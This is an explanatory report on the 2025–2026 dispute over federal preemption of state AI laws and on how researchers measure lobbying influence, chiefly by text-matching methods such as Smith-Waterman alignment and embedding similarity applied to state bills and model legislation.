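# Methods for Tracing Industry Influence in the Debate over Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

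## The fight over preemption and what counts as influence

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Preemption has been the central dispute in American AI policy since 2025. States have passed AI laws while Congress has passed no general AI statute, and President Donald Trump's administration, with much of the technology industry, has pressed for a single national rule. Companies, trade associations (organisations that companies fund to represent their shared interests), unions, consumer groups and AI-safety organisations all try to shape the result. Researchers and journalists who study how far any of these groups succeed have limited evidence: the wording of bills, lobbying and spending records, ties between organisations, and information from leaks, records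 requests and interviews.

### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, a federal statute contains a clause identifying the state laws it overrides. Even without such a clause, a judge can find conflict preemption if nobody could obey both laws at once, or if the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. Judges also infer preemption where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, but this is hard to argue about AI. A company that wants certainty will usually prefer an express clause, because otherwise it has to win a conflict argument in court against each state law separately.

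In July 2026, commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement about Colorado's AI Act and similar laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

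The drafters of an express preemption clause must also decide how much room to leave the states. Under a floor, federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require a higher one. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal standard. For instance, they cannot require nutrition labels on packaged food that differ from the federal ones. The word "preemption" covers both, so a company and a consumer group can each endorse "federal preemption" and want opposite things.

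A moratorium is a preemption clause that bars states from making or enforcing a class of laws for a set number of years. Congress can pair it with federal rules, but if it enacts the moratorium alone, nothing replaces the state laws until it ends. A moratorium on its own is also open to constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot directly order states not to legislate. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties, for example by giving them a right to be free of certain state rules.

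### The dispute since 2025

The House of Representatives passed the first AI moratorium in May 2025, as a clause in that year's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, despite heavy lobbying to keep it.

Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating preemption language again. On 26 November, opponents in Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers to object to any moratorium in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill (Office of Congresswoman Matsui, 2025). Congress passed the bill without one. Both attempts relied on legislation that Congress could hardly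 refuse to pass, which makes influence harder to trace. A clause inside such a bill may never face a vote of its own, and a member's vote on the whole bill reveals little about their position on the clause. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is a rare case of clear evidence about members' positions.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, officially published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order overturned no state law, as the law firm Taft explained in *Executive Order 14365*, but it put pressure on states. Trump directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also told officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would preempt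 conflicting state laws.

That proposal came out on 20 March 2026. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, described it as nonbinding recommendations that included "targeted" preemption. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared it with the December order and found that the proposal covered every topic the order had called for.

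The first detailed bipartisan text followed on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Section 121 would have imposed a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as eWeek reported in *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That is a moratorium by the definition above, but the draft would also have required the largest developers to publish and follow plans against catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits.

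*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sorts state laws into three groups according to how the draft would have treated them. The draft would have turned the leading state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) into national standards: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would have displaced California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires larger AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. It would have left alone state rules on how people deploy and use AI, along with product liability claims and general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy.

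By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. A law on training-data summaries such as AB 2013 seems to fall outside that wording, though the June draft would have preempted it. Trahan changed her position again on 19 November, calling for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.

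As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of this. Democrats take control in January, but Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, said any AI legislation faces steep odds while Trump remains president, since he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that must pass each year. Republicans tried the same approach twice in 2025. A federal floor would also leave room for dispute over whether a given state law counts as more protective.

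### The camps

Technology companies and venture capital investors praised the March recommendations, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), while legislators in states with AI laws objected. The industry's best argument is that a company trains one model and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily keep a separate version for each state. If fifty legislatures write their own definitions, thresholds and deadlines, the strictest state effectively sets policy for people who never voted for its lawmakers. The cost falls hardest on small firms, which have no compliance department. AB 2013, for example, applies to developers of every size, including volunteers on open-source projects. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, made a similar case. The bill summary they provided presented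 uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The strength of that argument depends on whether state rules conflict. Trahan's staff call the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws "closely related", which suggests that the largest developers now mostly have to satisfy similar rules several times. Conflicting rules would be a much better reason for a federal ceiling than duplicate paperwork is. The industry can answer that states have only just begun to regulate AI and that later laws may conflict.

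Opponents of preemption agree on little else. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed one the following month. Consumer groups such as EPIC also oppose preemption, as do unions, which look to the states for rules on automated hiring and surveillance at work. Their best argument is that Congress has not acted, so a moratorium would remove existing state protections in exchange for federal ones that may never arrive. The June draft supports them on one point, since its safety provisions came from state laws that might not have existed under an earlier moratorium.

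AI-safety groups have a more conditional position. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, called the same draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted too much. Someone with that view would accept preemption on better terms. Companies also disagree with each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium in June 2025. A researcher who assigns every company to one side and every advocacy group to the other will therefore get some positions wrong. Recording what each company and group said about each clause is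 safer.

### What influence means

People use "influence" to describe several different findings. Access means contact with officials, such as a meeting, a phone call or an invitation to testify. Activity is broader and covers what a group does to get its way, including lobbying, advertising, donations and drafting. A company may spend a lot on these activities without changing anything.

Preference attainment is how close a policy outcome comes to what a group asked for, whether or not the group caused it. Researchers often place positions on a scale and measure distances. If *p* is the group's request, *o* the outcome and *R* the length of the scale, then

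attainment = 1 − |*o* − *p*| / *R*

which gives 1 for a group that gets exactly what it wanted and 0 for one that ends up at the far end of the scale. The causal effect is a different quantity. It is the gap between the outcome and what would have happened without the group's efforts, and nobody can observe that second state of the world directly.

In this invented example, a company's attainment is higher when it has no influence than when it has some. Suppose the company wants three years of preemption, on a scale from zero to three. In one case, the bill's sponsors had already settled on three years and put that in the bill, so the company's attainment is 1 and its effect is zero. In another case, the sponsors had planned no preemption, and the company talked them into one year. Its attainment is then 1 − 2/3, or one third, but its effect is one year.

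Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker, notice-based replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The challengers got much of what they wanted without federal preemption. But Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he first signed it, and legislators had already postponed its start date, so some retreat was likely even without the lawsuits. Measuring attainment cannot show how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

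Influence is also hard to measure when lobbies oppose each other. If an industry group and a union push equally hard in opposite directions, the bill may not change, and a researcher who looks only for changes will conclude that neither had any effect. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür found weaknesses in each of the main methods (reconstructing events step by step, asking participants which groups had influence, and measuring preference attainment) and recommended combining them.

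Coordination means that advocates act on a shared plan, rather than reaching the same position separately, which is convergence. Lawyers summarising Trump's order and congressional sponsors promoting the FRONTIER Act both wrote of a "patchwork" of state rules. Critics of state regulation have used the word for decades, so its use in both places is not evidence of a plan. A shared draft, a common funder or an email setting out who will say what would be much better evidence. The same test should apply to a dozen advocacy groups that sign one letter and a dozen companies that belong to one trade group.

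None of these findings is an accusation. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their work but does not forbid it. Much of that work is supplying information. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them expertise, political intelligence and labour that a small congressional office cannot afford. By this account, a company engineer who explains why an audit rule would not work may improve the bill. Such help can also skew the bill toward groups that can pay for experts, because they supply more of it.

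### From preference to outcome

A claim that a group influenced a law involves four linked steps: the group has a preference, it acts on the preference, its wishes enter the text of a bill, and the bill changes the outcome. Each kind of evidence shows only some of these steps, and the others have to be inferred.

| Link | In the preemption fight | Evidence that observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A company wants state audit laws displaced | Public comments, testimony, model bills (templates for lawmakers to introduce), leaked drafts, interviews |
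| Activity | It lobbies Congress, or pays a trade group to do so | Lobbying reports, campaign finance and advertising records, network studies of who funds and joins what |
| Bill text | A clause on audits appears in a draft | Text matching between the clause and earlier documents |
| Outcome | Congress enacts the clause, or drops it | Votes, final statutes, court rulings |

These methods are weakest at connecting one step of influence to the next. Quarterly lobbying reports give the client, the issues and the money, but lobbyists need not disclose which side the client took. Text matching can show that a clause resembles a trade group's model bill, but not who wrote the words first or whether a legislator took them from a third document. For example, any match between the wording of the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 has an innocent explanation, because the earlier draft's sponsors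 openly set out to make state standards national. Documents from inside the process, such as the leaked bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, are the best evidence that a particular request became a particular clause. But they rarely surface, and when they do, it is usually because somebody had a reason to release them.

Stated preferences can also mislead researchers. A trade group that expects to bargain may ask for ten years of preemption and be content with three, and a researcher who takes the opening demand at face value will score a satisfied group as a loser. Scores also depend on the date of measurement. A company that wanted California's training-data law gone would have scored well against the June 2026 draft and badly against the July bill. It has gained nothing under the law as it stands in December.

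## How text matching finds copied legislative language

Text reuse is when two documents contain the same or nearly the same wording. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) explains that it is common in state legislatures, where many members lack the time or staff to draft every bill and copy from other states or interest groups. Much of this copying is harmless. Researchers can use it to study influence because a computer can search hundreds of thousands of bills for it, and anyone can compare the matching passages.

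The main technique is an algorithm that Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for finding similar stretches in two molecular sequences. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) used it to find earlier bills that contained provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied it to state bills. Most projects of this kind follow similar steps. Researchers collect the texts, clean them, pick out the pairs worth comparing, align each pair, discount standard legal wording, set a similarity threshold and read the matches that remain.

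### Collecting and cleaning the texts

Open States, a project once run by the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, copies bills from legislatures' websites. Linder and colleagues used about 500,000 of its bills from 2008 to 2015, though the years available varied by state. LegiScan tracks every bill introduced in the United States. USA Today and the Arizona Republic used nearly a million bills from LegiScan in a two-year investigation of copied bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a newsroom that worked with them.

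Model bills are harder to collect because many groups keep theirs private. The newspapers asked a dozen statehouse reporters to search groups' websites and news coverage and to interview lobbyists and lawmakers. The newspapers found more than 2,100 models this way and described the list as far from complete. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) partly fills this gap with LobbyBack, a program that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs a common version of that text. The result can suggest that a private model bill exists, but it does not identify an author, and the other states may have just copied the first state's bill.

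A study of one subject also needs a way to select the relevant bills. Langehennig and Roney (2026) started from about 1.45 million state bills and used keywords to pick out 3,124 on AI, checking the selection against a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan body that serves state lawmakers. Even a complete bill database would leave out documents important to the preemption fight, such as the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, company proposals, agency comments and leaked drafts. A researcher has to add these by hand. If one is missing, the search will find no copying from it, whether or not any occurred.

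Cleaning the text removes differences that have nothing to do with policy. Researchers usually strip out punctuation, titles and tables of contents, and some reduce words to their roots so that "walks" and "walking" match. Small inconsistencies remain. The Legislative Influence Detector (LID), a tool from the fellowship programme Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost perfectly with a 2012 Louisiana one. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* page shows that most of the remaining differences were misspellings or formatting, such as "16" in one bill and "sixteen" in the other.

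Researchers also have to decide how to divide bills and which pairs to compare. Wilkerson and colleagues split the bills of the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 sections because drafting rules call for one proposal per section. Studies of copying between states usually exclude pairs from the same state because legislators often reintroduce a failed bill almost unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, found that pattern among AI bills too.

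### Choosing which pairs to compare

Half a million bills make about 125 billion pairs. DSSG estimated that aligning all of its documents could take thousands of years, so every large project first applies a faster filter.

Linder and colleagues used the search engine Elasticsearch to pick each bill's 25 most distinctive five-word strings, those frequent in that bill and rare elsewhere. It then ranked the other bills by how well they matched those strings, and the researchers aligned only the top 500. LID kept the top 100. Wilkerson and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing only sections that shared ten-word strings, which cut 7.2 billion pairs to about 1.6 million and reduced computing time to a couple of hours. The newspapers required a shared keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion", and at least one shared six-word string.

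Later steps cannot recover a pair that the filter drops. A ten-word string no longer matches if a drafter changes a single word, so the strict test suits a search for near-verbatim copying within Congress. Linder and colleagues chose a looser test because states format bills differently and put their own names in the text. To check whether their cap was too low, they raised it to 1,000 and found that the number of bills with even modest scores never reached 500.

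### Aligning two passages

Smith-Waterman alignment finds and scores the best-matching stretch in two texts. It adds points when two words match and subtracts them for a mismatch or a gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks. It can find one borrowed page in a 900-page bill, even when a method that compares whole documents would rate the bill and its source as unrelated.

The computer fills in a grid, with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other along the top. Using +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or gap, the score in each cell is

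*M*(*i*, *j*) = max { *M*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *M*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *M*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1, 0 }

where *s* is +2 if word *i* of one text is the same as word *j* of the other, and −1 if it is not. The four options are to pair the two words, to skip a word in either text, or to give up and start again from zero. The highest number in the grid marks the end of the best alignment. The computer then traces its path back until it reaches a zero, which marks the beginning.

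Linder and colleagues illustrate the method with two bills to join a proposed compact between states for a balanced federal budget. In both, the matching passage starts with "is amended by adding" and ends with "compact for a balanced budget". Between those phrases, the Alaska bill has "new sections to read: article 6" and the North Carolina bill has "a new article to read: article 80". The score stays at zero until the word "is" because the words before it do not match.

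| Alaska | North Carolina | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | +8 | 8 |
| (gap) | a | −1 | 7 |
| new | new | +2 | 9 |
| sections | article | −1 | 8 |
| to read: article | to read: article | +6 | 14 |
| 6 | 80 | −1 | 13 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | +10 | 23 |

The alignment has 13 matches, 2 mismatches and 1 gap, so it scores 26 − 3 = 23. The exact phrase "compact for a balanced budget" would score 10 on its own. The algorithm continues past each mismatch or gap because the surrounding matches add more points than it subtracts. If the two bills had differed for long enough in the middle, the running score would have fallen to zero and the title would have formed a separate alignment.

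Projects choose different point values. LID's published data use the +2 and −1 above. Linder and colleagues used +3 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap, which had worked best in an earlier test on 165 bills hand-labelled by experts. They also subtracted fewer points for each additional word in a gap than for the first, since a drafter who inserts a ten-word phrase has made one edit.

A local method helps when only parts of two sections match. Wilkerson and colleagues traced a provision on breaks for nursing mothers into the Affordable Care Act from a Senate bill that never got out of committee. The matching text covered only 59 per cent of one section and 55 per cent of the other, yet both required employers to provide break time and a private place.

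### Discounting boilerplate

Only 10 of the 23 points in the balanced-budget example come from the compact's title. The other 13 come from words such as "is amended by adding" and "to read", which legislators use to add almost anything to a state code. Such boilerplate, the standard legal or procedural wording that many unrelated bills share, can produce high scores even when the bills have no policy in common. If the opening clauses of two states' bills ("Be it enacted by the Senate...") matched for ten words, they would score 20, nearly as much as the whole example.

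Linder and colleagues reduce the score of any alignment whose vocabulary is common among other alignments. They measure this with cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts and compares the two lists. It ranges from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. They compare each alignment with 1,000 others drawn at random and calculate

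adjusted score = score × (1 − mean cosine similarity to the 1,000 alignments)

If the balanced-budget alignment had a mean similarity of 0.6, its score would fall from 23 to 23 × 0.4 = 9.2. An alignment with the same initial score but more distinctive wording, and a mean similarity of 0.1, would score 20.7. The formula discounts the five words of the title at the same rate as the standard legal wording before them. The result also depends on where the 1,000 alignments come from. A standard definition of artificial intelligence looks distinctive beside alignments from bills on every subject, but it would look like boilerplate beside alignments from AI bills alone.

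Wilkerson and colleagues had people label examples and trained a classifier to remove boilerplate, which sorted about 86 per cent of cases correctly. Labelling takes a lot of work, though, and some wording is only partly standard. A section that creates a commission or requires a report may be routine in one bill and the main purpose of another. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, used a simpler method and deleted every subsection with a heading on a list of routine ones. This removed 26,055 of 175,736 subsections, but it misses standard wording under headings not on the list.

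### Setting a threshold

Researchers must then choose a threshold, the lowest score at which a pair counts as a match. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real matches, but lowers recall, the share of real matches that get flagged.

DSSG found that scores above 100 gave a decent set of matches, and advised users worried about missing bills to check lower scores too. At 2 points a word, a score of 100 requires at least 50 matching words. The newspapers used a 100-point scale and reported only bills that scored 80 or more. They estimated that another 10,000 bills below that cutoff were probably copies. The cutoff was sensible for journalists, because a false match could mean wrongly accusing a named legislator. A researcher estimating how common copying is would have more reason to use a lower cutoff and check a sample by hand.

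Researchers cannot simply reuse a threshold from another project. Wilkerson and colleagues settled on 1,046, but they counted matching characters, whereas LID counted words. The right threshold also depends on the subject. Members of Congress introduce hundreds of bills to suspend particular import duties, and some differ only in the few characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. Any threshold that works for health care would flag nearly all of these bills.

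To test their threshold, Wilkerson and colleagues had three people judge 3,400 alignments that involved the Affordable Care Act. About 16 per cent contained a shared policy idea. After the boilerplate filter, the threshold of 1,046 found 97.3 per cent of the real matches (recall), and 65 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real (precision). Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the filter had missed. The 97.3 per cent overstates recall because the researchers sampled only alignments that the algorithm had already found. It excludes any provision reworded so heavily that the two texts no longer shared a ten-word string.

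### The Linder validation

Linder and colleagues tested their scores on a much harder problem, with about 225 million alignments from half a million bills. The median score was 18, and only about 1.3 million alignments (0.6 per cent) scored above 100. The balanced-budget passages would score 32 under their method, so an extract that short would not stand out.

As an independent check, the researchers used NCSL tables that list bills on the same topic. They matched 1,000 bills from 34 of these tables to their database, which gave about 490,000 pairs of bills from different states. In 6 per cent of the pairs, both bills came from the same table. The researchers then tested how well the alignment score identified those same-table pairs.

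The area under the precision-recall curve combines precision and recall across every possible threshold. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of real cases, which was 0.06 here. Alignment scored 0.17, and plain cosine similarity, which ignores word order, scored 0.15. The difference was statistically significant, but word order added little on this test. Above an alignment score of 100, precision was high and recall was close to zero.

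Recall was low probably because most pairs from the same NCSL table had no common text to find. The NCSL groups bills by topic, and two legislators can write about the same topic independently or even take opposite sides. The test therefore shows that a high score is good evidence of similar policy, and that most bills on similar subjects do not get a high score. It cannot show what share of copied bills the method finds, since nobody had a full list of copied bills to compare against. A low score is also weak evidence against influence. If a trade group persuaded two legislators to write a three-year moratorium and each used their own drafter, the alignment score could be close to zero.

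Two further tests support the measure. Pairs of states in which one had a record of adopting the other's policies had total alignment scores about 46 per cent higher than other pairs. Sponsors of the highest-scoring pairs of bills tended to be close in ideology, though ideology made almost no difference to the score of a typical pair. Both results are consistent with copying, but they would also appear if like-minded legislators drew on a common source.

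### Reading the matches

An alignment score does not show who copied whom. Researchers start with the dates to work this out, but dates can mislead. A bill may circulate privately for months before it is introduced, and most laws go through several public versions, so wording in a failed bill may come from an early version of the bill that later passed. Wilkerson and colleagues found 44,000 alignments above their threshold across the 2009–10 Congress. They narrowed these to 2,474 by keeping only cases where the law passed after the other bill was introduced, and by removing boilerplate and subjects with near-identical bills. They acknowledged that even in these cases the other bill might have taken its wording from an early version of the law, because they had not checked what each law contained when it was first introduced.

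The two texts may also share a common source, such as a federal statute, a uniform law or an older bill in a third state. For example, the balanced-budget bills in Alaska and North Carolina proposed the same compact, and states that join a compact have to enact substantially the same text, so a long match between the bills is expected. Anyone interpreting a match has to consider whether two drafters would have had another reason to use the same wording.

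The best confirmation comes from outside the text. The alignment could only suggest a link between the health-care law and a bill on breaks for nursing mothers introduced by Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat. Maloney confirmed the link on her website, where she wrote that she had worked with Senator Jeff Merkley to get a provision of her bill into the law.

### Methods that tolerate rewriting

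Alignment measures shared wording, not shared legal effect. Suppose one bill contains this invented sentence: "A developer shall publish a summary of its safety plan within 30 days of release." The table shows how four versions of it in a second bill would score, again using +2 and −1.

| Wording in the second bill | Score | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 30 | None |
| "shall" becomes "may" | 27 | Removes it |
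| "safety" becomes "security", and 30 becomes 60 | 24 | Changes its subject and deadline |
| "Companies that build covered models must make an overview of their safety measures public no later than a month after launch." | 3 | Almost none |

The version that abolishes the duty scores 27, while the version that keeps it in new words scores 3. The method can also miss copied ideas completely. Mitt Romney, who signed the 2006 Massachusetts health reform as governor, said its requirement to buy insurance came from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Text matching would detect that chain only if the drafters had also kept the wording.

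The newspapers' 100-point score is less tolerant of edits than alignment. It combines the length of the longest common string with the number of common strings of at least five words and of at least ten. If a drafter changed every fifth word, the two texts would have no five-word string in common, but the alignment score would still rise by 7 points for every five words. The advantage of the newspapers' score is that readers can understand it. Joe Walsh, who helped build LID, reviewed the investigation and praised the scoring as easy to explain.

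Fuzzy sentence matching compares individual sentences and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) and Brown University used this method on AI bills. Changing "shall" to "may" in the invented sentence alters 1 word in 15, so the two versions are 93 per cent alike. The method works well when a drafter moves sentences around, whereas Smith-Waterman reports only the best single stretch. Fuzzy matching also handles small substitutions, but it misses true paraphrases and produces false matches on short routine sentences.

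A smaller change to Smith-Waterman is to reduce the penalty for swapping a word for a close synonym. In *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, Furnas did this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. If a mismatch normally loses 1 point, a pair of words with a similarity of 0.8 would gain 0.6 instead. Furnas tested the method on tweets from members of Congress and their challengers, and it raised the scores of messages that differed only in phrases such as "our nation" and "our country". He suggested that exact matching may suit legislation better, since replacing "shall" with "may" can change what a provision does.

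Trained classifiers can recognize similar text despite more changes in wording. Kim and colleagues had people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from congressional bills into five grades, from unrelated to identical, and trained language models on the results. RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.8 out of 100, and 79.9 after extra training on artificially edited pairs. Smith-Waterman, an alignment method, reached 37.7. Part of that gap arises because raw alignment scores grow with length. Two identical short subsections can score lower than two long ones that share half their text, so the score is a poor guide to five grades of similarity. The gap was much smaller when the researchers applied both methods to whole sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled, with RoBERTa scoring 45.3 and Smith-Waterman 39.8.

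Sentence embeddings extend the idea to whole passages. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the researcher compares the lists. This can catch the paraphrase in the last row of the table. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), researchers looked for biblical passages in Augustine of Hippo's work. A tool that combined shared word strings with Smith-Waterman was very precise but missed most inexact quotations. Tuning improved it a great deal, but it still fell well short of the embedding models. Embeddings may work less well on statutes, because drafters repeat the same formulas so often. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) compared an embedding model with keyword search on legal text, and in some cases only the keyword search found the right passage.

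To choose pairs of subsections for people to label, Kim and colleagues started with those that an embedding model had rated at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity. After boilerplate was removed, the labellers judged 51 per cent of the pairs unrelated. Newer models are better, but a person, or at least a more careful program, still needs to confirm that passages with a high similarity score are related.

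Large language models can do more of the reading themselves. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposed an assistant that would search bills by meaning and then run conventional text-similarity functions on the results. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) gave a model the text of a law before and after a proposed amendment, asked it to write a sentence that a lobby supporting the change might put in its position paper, and then searched real position papers for similar sentences. This method can connect an amendment that swaps two words with a ten-page policy argument. But because the model wrote one side of the comparison, a match shows at most that the lobby wanted something like the amendment, which is evidence of preference attainment but not of where the amendment came from.

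Methods that accept paraphrase provide weaker evidence of copying than methods that look for identical wording, because two drafters who want the same policy will often write provisions with the same meaning. Anyone who set out to stop states from regulating AI development for a few years could arrive at something like the moratorium in the June 2026 draft. Two drafters working separately will almost never produce the same fifty distinctive words, so once a researcher has ruled out a common source, a match that long is hard to explain except by copying. Some details can survive rewriting and still point to a source, such as an odd numerical cutoff or a list of exceptions in the same unusual order. These are better evidence than similar meaning, though a common source could explain them too.

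Exact matching and searching by meaning work well together. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva, et al., 2026) compared state guidance on AI in schools with a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, by counting shared ten-word phrases and using sentence embeddings. Wyoming's guidance used the template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. Most of the states cited TeachAI openly. Without such a citation, a researcher would need to search by meaning to find possible matches, check how much exact wording survived, and then look for a document or person to explain how the wording got there.

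## What text matching showed before AI

Researchers and journalists spent about a decade searching legislation for copied text before preemption of AI laws became a national dispute. *The Legislative Influence Detector* reports 45,405 instances of text shared between two state bills and 14,137 of text shared between a bill and a model bill.

The match totals are weak evidence of how many bills legislators copied, or from whom. If ten states introduce the same interest group's template, there are ten matches between the template and the bills, but 45 matching pairs among the bills themselves. If the group never published its template, text matching can find only the 45. Finding three times as many matches between states as between states and interest groups therefore doesn't show that legislators copy other states three times as often.

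### How many copied bills became law

The newspaper investigation "Copy, Paste, Legislate" counted bills instead. According to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, it found at least 10,000 bills from 2010 to 2018 that legislators had copied almost entirely from a model, and more than 2,100 of those became law. The copied bills were about one in every hundred searched. This count is a minimum because the list of models was incomplete and the cutoff for a match was strict. In a parallel analysis, reporters at the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases, a looser standard that probably let in some boilerplate.

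Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, and Konstantin Kashin studied model bills from a single source over a longer period. That source, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), brings conservative state legislators and companies together to write model bills. ALEC refused a request for its records, according to *The Lavatories of Democracy*, Farrell's (2019) review of Hertel-Fernandez's book *State Capture*. The researchers used leaked documents instead, and scanned old bills in state legislative libraries. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 ALEC proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013, using a classifier that looks for shared concepts as well as shared wording.

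| Count | Models and period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today and Arizona Republic | Over 2,100, from many groups, 2010–18 | 10,000+ | 2,100+ | About 21% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Nearly 1,000, from ALEC, 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| ALEC's own claim | ALEC models, 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |

The first two totals are close only by chance, because the newspapers used more models, fewer years and a stricter test of copying.

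Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimated that bills derived from ALEC made up 0.8 per cent of bills introduced and 0.7 per cent of bills enacted. Those shares imply that about 15 per cent of ALEC-derived bills passed, compared with 17 per cent of all bills, though the two rates may be equal after allowing for rounding. ALEC's bills therefore did no better than average, which is surprising given the group's reputation for unusual power. The comparison is rough, however, because the average includes many routine measures that nobody opposes.

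A match also reveals little about how a bill came about. Rui Kaneya, a reporter at the Center for Public Integrity, investigated a bill that let car dealers sell used cars under recall as long as they disclosed the recall somewhere in the paperwork. Legislators had introduced versions in 11 states. Kaneya found that a trade group, Automotive Trade Association Executives, had written the bill.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, reporters interviewed 44 legislators who had sponsored or signed on to model bills, and most were open about where the text came from.

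### Legislatures with little staff and time

Hertel-Fernandez argued in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that business groups gain influence by doing work that part-time legislators with few staff cannot do themselves. ALEC offers ready-made bills, research and expert witnesses. At the time, legislators paid $50 a year to belong, and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. If the argument is right, states whose legislators have the least staff and time should pass the most ALEC bills.

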